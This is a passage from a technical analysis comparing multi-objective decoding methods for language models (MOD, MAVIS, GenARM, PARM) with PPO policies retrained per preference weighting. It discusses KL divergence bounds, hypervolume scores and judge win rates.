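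Carleton and colleagues' own method, MAVIS, leaves the base model unchanged. For each reward, it trains a small value model to predict, from a partial response, the final reward minus the KL penalty. During generation, it sums the predicted values using the preference weights and raises the probability of tokens with high totals. They report that MAVIS's frontier lies outside MOD's on the assistant and summarisation tasks, and matches or exceeds that of the retrained policies.

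The MAVIS researchers show the frontiers only as plots and do not discuss how MOD compares with the retrained policies. Wherever MAVIS only matches the retrained policies, those policies must be ahead of MOD. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers claim only that MAVIS "approaches" the performance of retraining, which would put MOD behind more generally. The evidence therefore leans towards MOD lagging behind the retrained policies by an unknown amount.

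MOD's lag behind MAVIS probably has little to do with token-level error, because MAVIS should have the same error. Averaging exact value functions gives the token-level mixture, as in the robot-control work of Haarnoja and colleagues, so MAVIS and MOD would be the same policy if the value models and specialists were perfect. Carleton and colleagues argue that mixtures such as MOD can become incoherent when the specialists favour incompatible tokens, and that combining values avoids this, but that advantage would not exist in the exact case.

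In practice, the value models are approximate, MAVIS considers only the base model's most likely tokens, and its developers tune how strongly the values influence token choice. This equivalence still suggests that combining values token by token can reach the frontier of PPO policies retrained for each weighting, at least for responses of up to 128 tokens.

### How far the PPO policies were from their own optimum

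The same study also reports the specialists' KL divergence from the reference policy, which the original comparisons did not include. These figures give a lower bound on how far each specialist was from its optimum. The optimum's regularised objective is at least as high as that of MAVIS, so the specialist's divergence from the optimum is at least MAVIS's objective minus the specialist's, divided by β. The last column of the next table gives this bound for the 7B models with β = 0.1, the coefficient at the start of PPO training.

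| Reward | PPO specialist: reward | PPO specialist: KL (nats) | MAVIS: reward | MAVIS: KL (nats) | Specialist's minimum divergence from the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.104 | 17.81 | 2.311 | 18.64 | 1.2 |
| Harmlessness | 2.459 | 4.23 | 2.656 | 4.65 | 1.6 |
| Humour | 2.362 | 10.43 | 2.376 | 3.78 | 6.8 |
| Summary quality | 1.585 | 7.91 | 1.746 | 9.73 | no information |
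| Faithfulness | −0.536 | 3.93 | −0.346 | 2.25 | 3.6 |

The humour result is the clearest. MAVIS earned the same reward as the specialist with 6.65 nats less divergence, so the specialist was at least that far from its optimum, whatever the value of β. That is about ten times the token-level error that Hamidieh and colleagues estimated for two rewards. The limits for helpfulness and harmlessness are less certain, because the rewards vary by up to 0.1, which is 1 nat at this β. MAVIS also has an unfair advantage, because Carleton and colleagues kept training its value models until they beat the baselines' average reward on the test prompts at a similar or lower divergence.

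The retrained 7B policies used the same PPO settings, so they probably missed their optima by similar amounts. If so, a comparison between MOD and retraining on this task would mostly measure the difference between two sets of training errors.

The KL penalty is another complication. Carleton and colleagues give PPO both a target divergence and an initial coefficient, which suggests that the coefficient changed during training to keep each policy near the target. If so, the specialists would have ended with different values of β, which violates one of MOD's conditions. The retrained policies would have had the same target at every weighting, which could have given them more reward but also more divergence. This can't be checked because Carleton and colleagues tabulate no divergences for MOD or the retrained policies.

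They also used Qwen2.5-72B as a judge to compare answers at equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. It preferred MAVIS to MOD in 56.5% of comparisons with the 7B model and 59.5% with the 13B model. With 100 prompts, each judged in both orders, the margin of error is 7 to 10 points, so MAVIS has no clear lead at 7B and at most a slight one at 13B. This comparison did not include the retrained policies.

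The closest equivalent in that test to a policy retrained on the weighted reward is one trained on mixed objectives with online DPO, which is given the desired weights in its prompt. It beat MAVIS in 64.5% of comparisons at 7B but lost in 62% at 13B. According to Carleton and colleagues, it also responded much less reliably than MAVIS to changes in the weights.

### A product that includes the base model

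Xu and colleagues found that their mixture "performs comparably" to policies retrained with PPO for each weighting. Both methods started from Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 compared each method's answers to 500 prompts with the base model's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They too show the frontiers only as a plot. A win rate near 50% from 500 prompts has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the methods could still differ by about that much.

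Their mixture differs from MOD in one important way. Each guiding model q_i is itself a language model, trained on labelled pairs so that its log-probability for a response serves as the reward. The next-token rule is

$$\pi(v|x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v|x,y_{<t})\; q_1(v|x,y_{<t})^{c_1}\, q_2(v|x,y_{<t})^{c_2}$$

where c₁ is the coefficient for helpfulness and c₂ the one for harmlessness. Xu and colleagues vary c₁ from 0 to 1 and keep c₁ + 0.2c₂ equal to 1. The exponents, including the base model's exponent of 1, therefore add up to 2 when only helpfulness counts and to 6 when only harmlessness counts. MOD's exponents always add up to 1.

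The larger exponents in this product can cause a token-level error even where its components agree, as in the favourite-authors test. Unlike MOD, it therefore still has an error at the ends of the frontier. Xu and colleagues prove that a log-probability can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. This justifies the product for whole responses, but the proof doesn't cover their sampler, which renormalises after every token.

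If a product with this additional source of error can perform about as well as retrained policies, token-level mixing does not seem to be a serious handicap on short safety answers. There are two reasons for caution. First, the large exponents also make the output less random. A guiding model that had learned nothing, and so still matched the base model, would have the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to between 1/2 and 1/6, and GPT-4 may simply prefer less random text. Second, the two methods optimized different rewards. The guiding models were trained on labelled pairs, while PPO used separate reward models from earlier work on safety. Their coefficients also follow different rules, so only the frontiers can be compared, not the policies at a given weighting.

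### Comparison with a model that takes the weights as input

Lin and colleagues report the only numerical frontier scores for MOD in these studies, using two measures on which higher is better. Their method, PARM, trains one guiding model on all objectives at once. The preference weights set some of its parameters, so a user can change the balance between objectives without retraining. In the safety test, all methods started from Alpaca-7B. In the 65B test, the models tuned from Alpaca-7B guided a larger base model, using a variant of MOD that Shi and colleagues proposed for this purpose.

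| Task | Method | Hypervolume | Mean weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, 7B | Rewarded soup | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| Safety, 7B | MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| Safety, 7B | GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| Safety, 7B | PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |
| Safety, 65B | MOD variant | 96.57 | 2.94 |
| Safety, 65B | GenARM | 114.76 | 1.81 |
| Safety, 65B | PARM | 121.73 | 3.46 |
| Assistant, three rewards | MOD variant | 42.92 | 0.92 |
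| Assistant, three rewards | GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 |
| Assistant, three rewards | PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 |

The mean weighted reward, which Lin and colleagues call the mean inner product, is the weighted reward averaged over all weightings. Unlike the hypervolume, it penalises a method that reaches good trade-offs at the wrong weights. On safety, for example, GenARM has a larger hypervolume than MOD but a far lower mean weighted reward.

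Lin and colleagues attribute this mismatch to training the guiding models separately. But if the specialists are optimal, training them separately does no harm at the level of whole responses, so the cause must be imperfect training, token-level mixing or the choice of coefficients. The coefficients are a plausible cause because Xu and colleagues allowed the harmlessness coefficient to reach five times the maximum for helpfulness, whereas Lin and colleagues made the two add up to 1. Lin and colleagues also trained both guiding models with a scale parameter of 0.01, although Xu and colleagues had used 0.5 for helpfulness. The GenARM figures may therefore reflect the setup of the baseline more than the method.

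PARM's hypervolume is 26% higher than MOD's on the 7B safety task, 26% higher than that of MOD's variant at 65B, and 91% higher than MOD's on the three-reward assistant task. Hypervolume exaggerates such differences because it multiplies the rewards together. If every reward had improved by the same proportion, measured from the reference point, each would be about 12% higher on the safety task and 24% higher on the assistant task.

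These gaps are weaker evidence than a comparison with retrained policies because even a perfectly trained PARM would miss MOD's target. For each pair of responses, PARM minimises the weighted average of the losses on the separate preference labels, so it learns the weighted average of the probabilities that labellers prefer a response. MOD and MORLHF are designed to optimise the weighted average of the rewards. Suppose one response is better by 4 units on one reward and worse by 1 unit on another. At equal weights, the weighted reward favours it by 1.5 units. The preference probabilities are 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63, equivalent to a reward difference of only 0.5 units.

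Training also differed. PARM had two passes through the data and each MOD specialist had one, although the two specialists together had as much training as PARM. The specialists also used a very weak DPO penalty (β = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the helpfulness specialist of Xu and colleagues on the same data), so they can move far from the reference policy, where mixing is riskiest. PARM may already be ahead at the ends of the frontier, where MOD has no token-level error, but an average over eleven weightings cannot distinguish a lead there from one in the middle.

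### Looking for a pattern in the gap

If uneven disagreement between specialists caused MOD's lag, the lag should follow the earlier rule for lightly tuned specialists and be about 2.25 times as large at a weight of 0.4 as at 0.2. Carleton and colleagues don't report the lag at each weight, and the difference would be hard to see with only 100 prompts. An error of the size measured for two rewards would be expected to cause a loss of about 0.06 units at β = 0.1, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.1 that they report for the helpfulness specialist's reward.

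Carleton and colleagues also ran PARM on the safety task. With a single objective, MAVIS earned 36% more helpfulness reward and 22% more harmlessness reward than PARM, but at equal weights the judge preferred MAVIS in only 52% of comparisons. MAVIS may lose some of its advantage at intermediate weights because it combines separately trained value models. Percentages of reward can't be compared with win rates, however, so these results only hint at this expected loss.

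The specialists' divergences from the reference give a rough prediction of which tasks leave the most room for error. If both specialists change the reference's next-token probabilities only slightly at each step, and their changes are unrelated, then at equal weights the average accumulated disagreement is about a quarter of the sum of their divergences. This average is an upper bound on the token-level error.

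| Pair of rewards | Token limit | 7B (nats) | 13B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary quality, faithfulness | 48 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmlessness, humour | 128 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 128 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Helpfulness, humour | 128 | 7.1 | 9.1 |

Changes in opposite directions could double these values, and similar changes would reduce them. By this estimate, MOD should do worst when helpfulness is one of the rewards, and worse at 13B than at 7B. The judge's preference for MAVIS over MOD rose from 56.5% at 7B to 59.5% at 13B, but this increase is well within the margin of error. Carleton and colleagues did not retrain policies at 13B, where the prediction would be easiest to test.

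The assumption of slight, unrelated changes may fail for strongly tuned models. On the safety task, with responses of up to 512 tokens, MAVIS was 40.1 and 17.7 nats from the reference when it followed each objective alone. If the changes were slight and unrelated, they would partly average out at equal weights, leaving a divergence of about 14 nats, but the measured divergence was 30.4. Mixtures of strongly tuned models may therefore stay much further from the reference than expected from calculations for light tuning. Nobody has retrained a policy at these weights to check whether the exact optimum would also be further away than expected.

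Response length doesn't explain the results either. MOD trails the competing method on summaries of at most 48 tokens, assistant answers of at most 128 and safety answers of up to 1,024, but the rewards, training algorithm and competing method also differ between these tests. The longest answers also come from the test with the weakest KL penalty. Isolating the effect of length would require running the same specialists with different token limits and logging the disagreement at each step.
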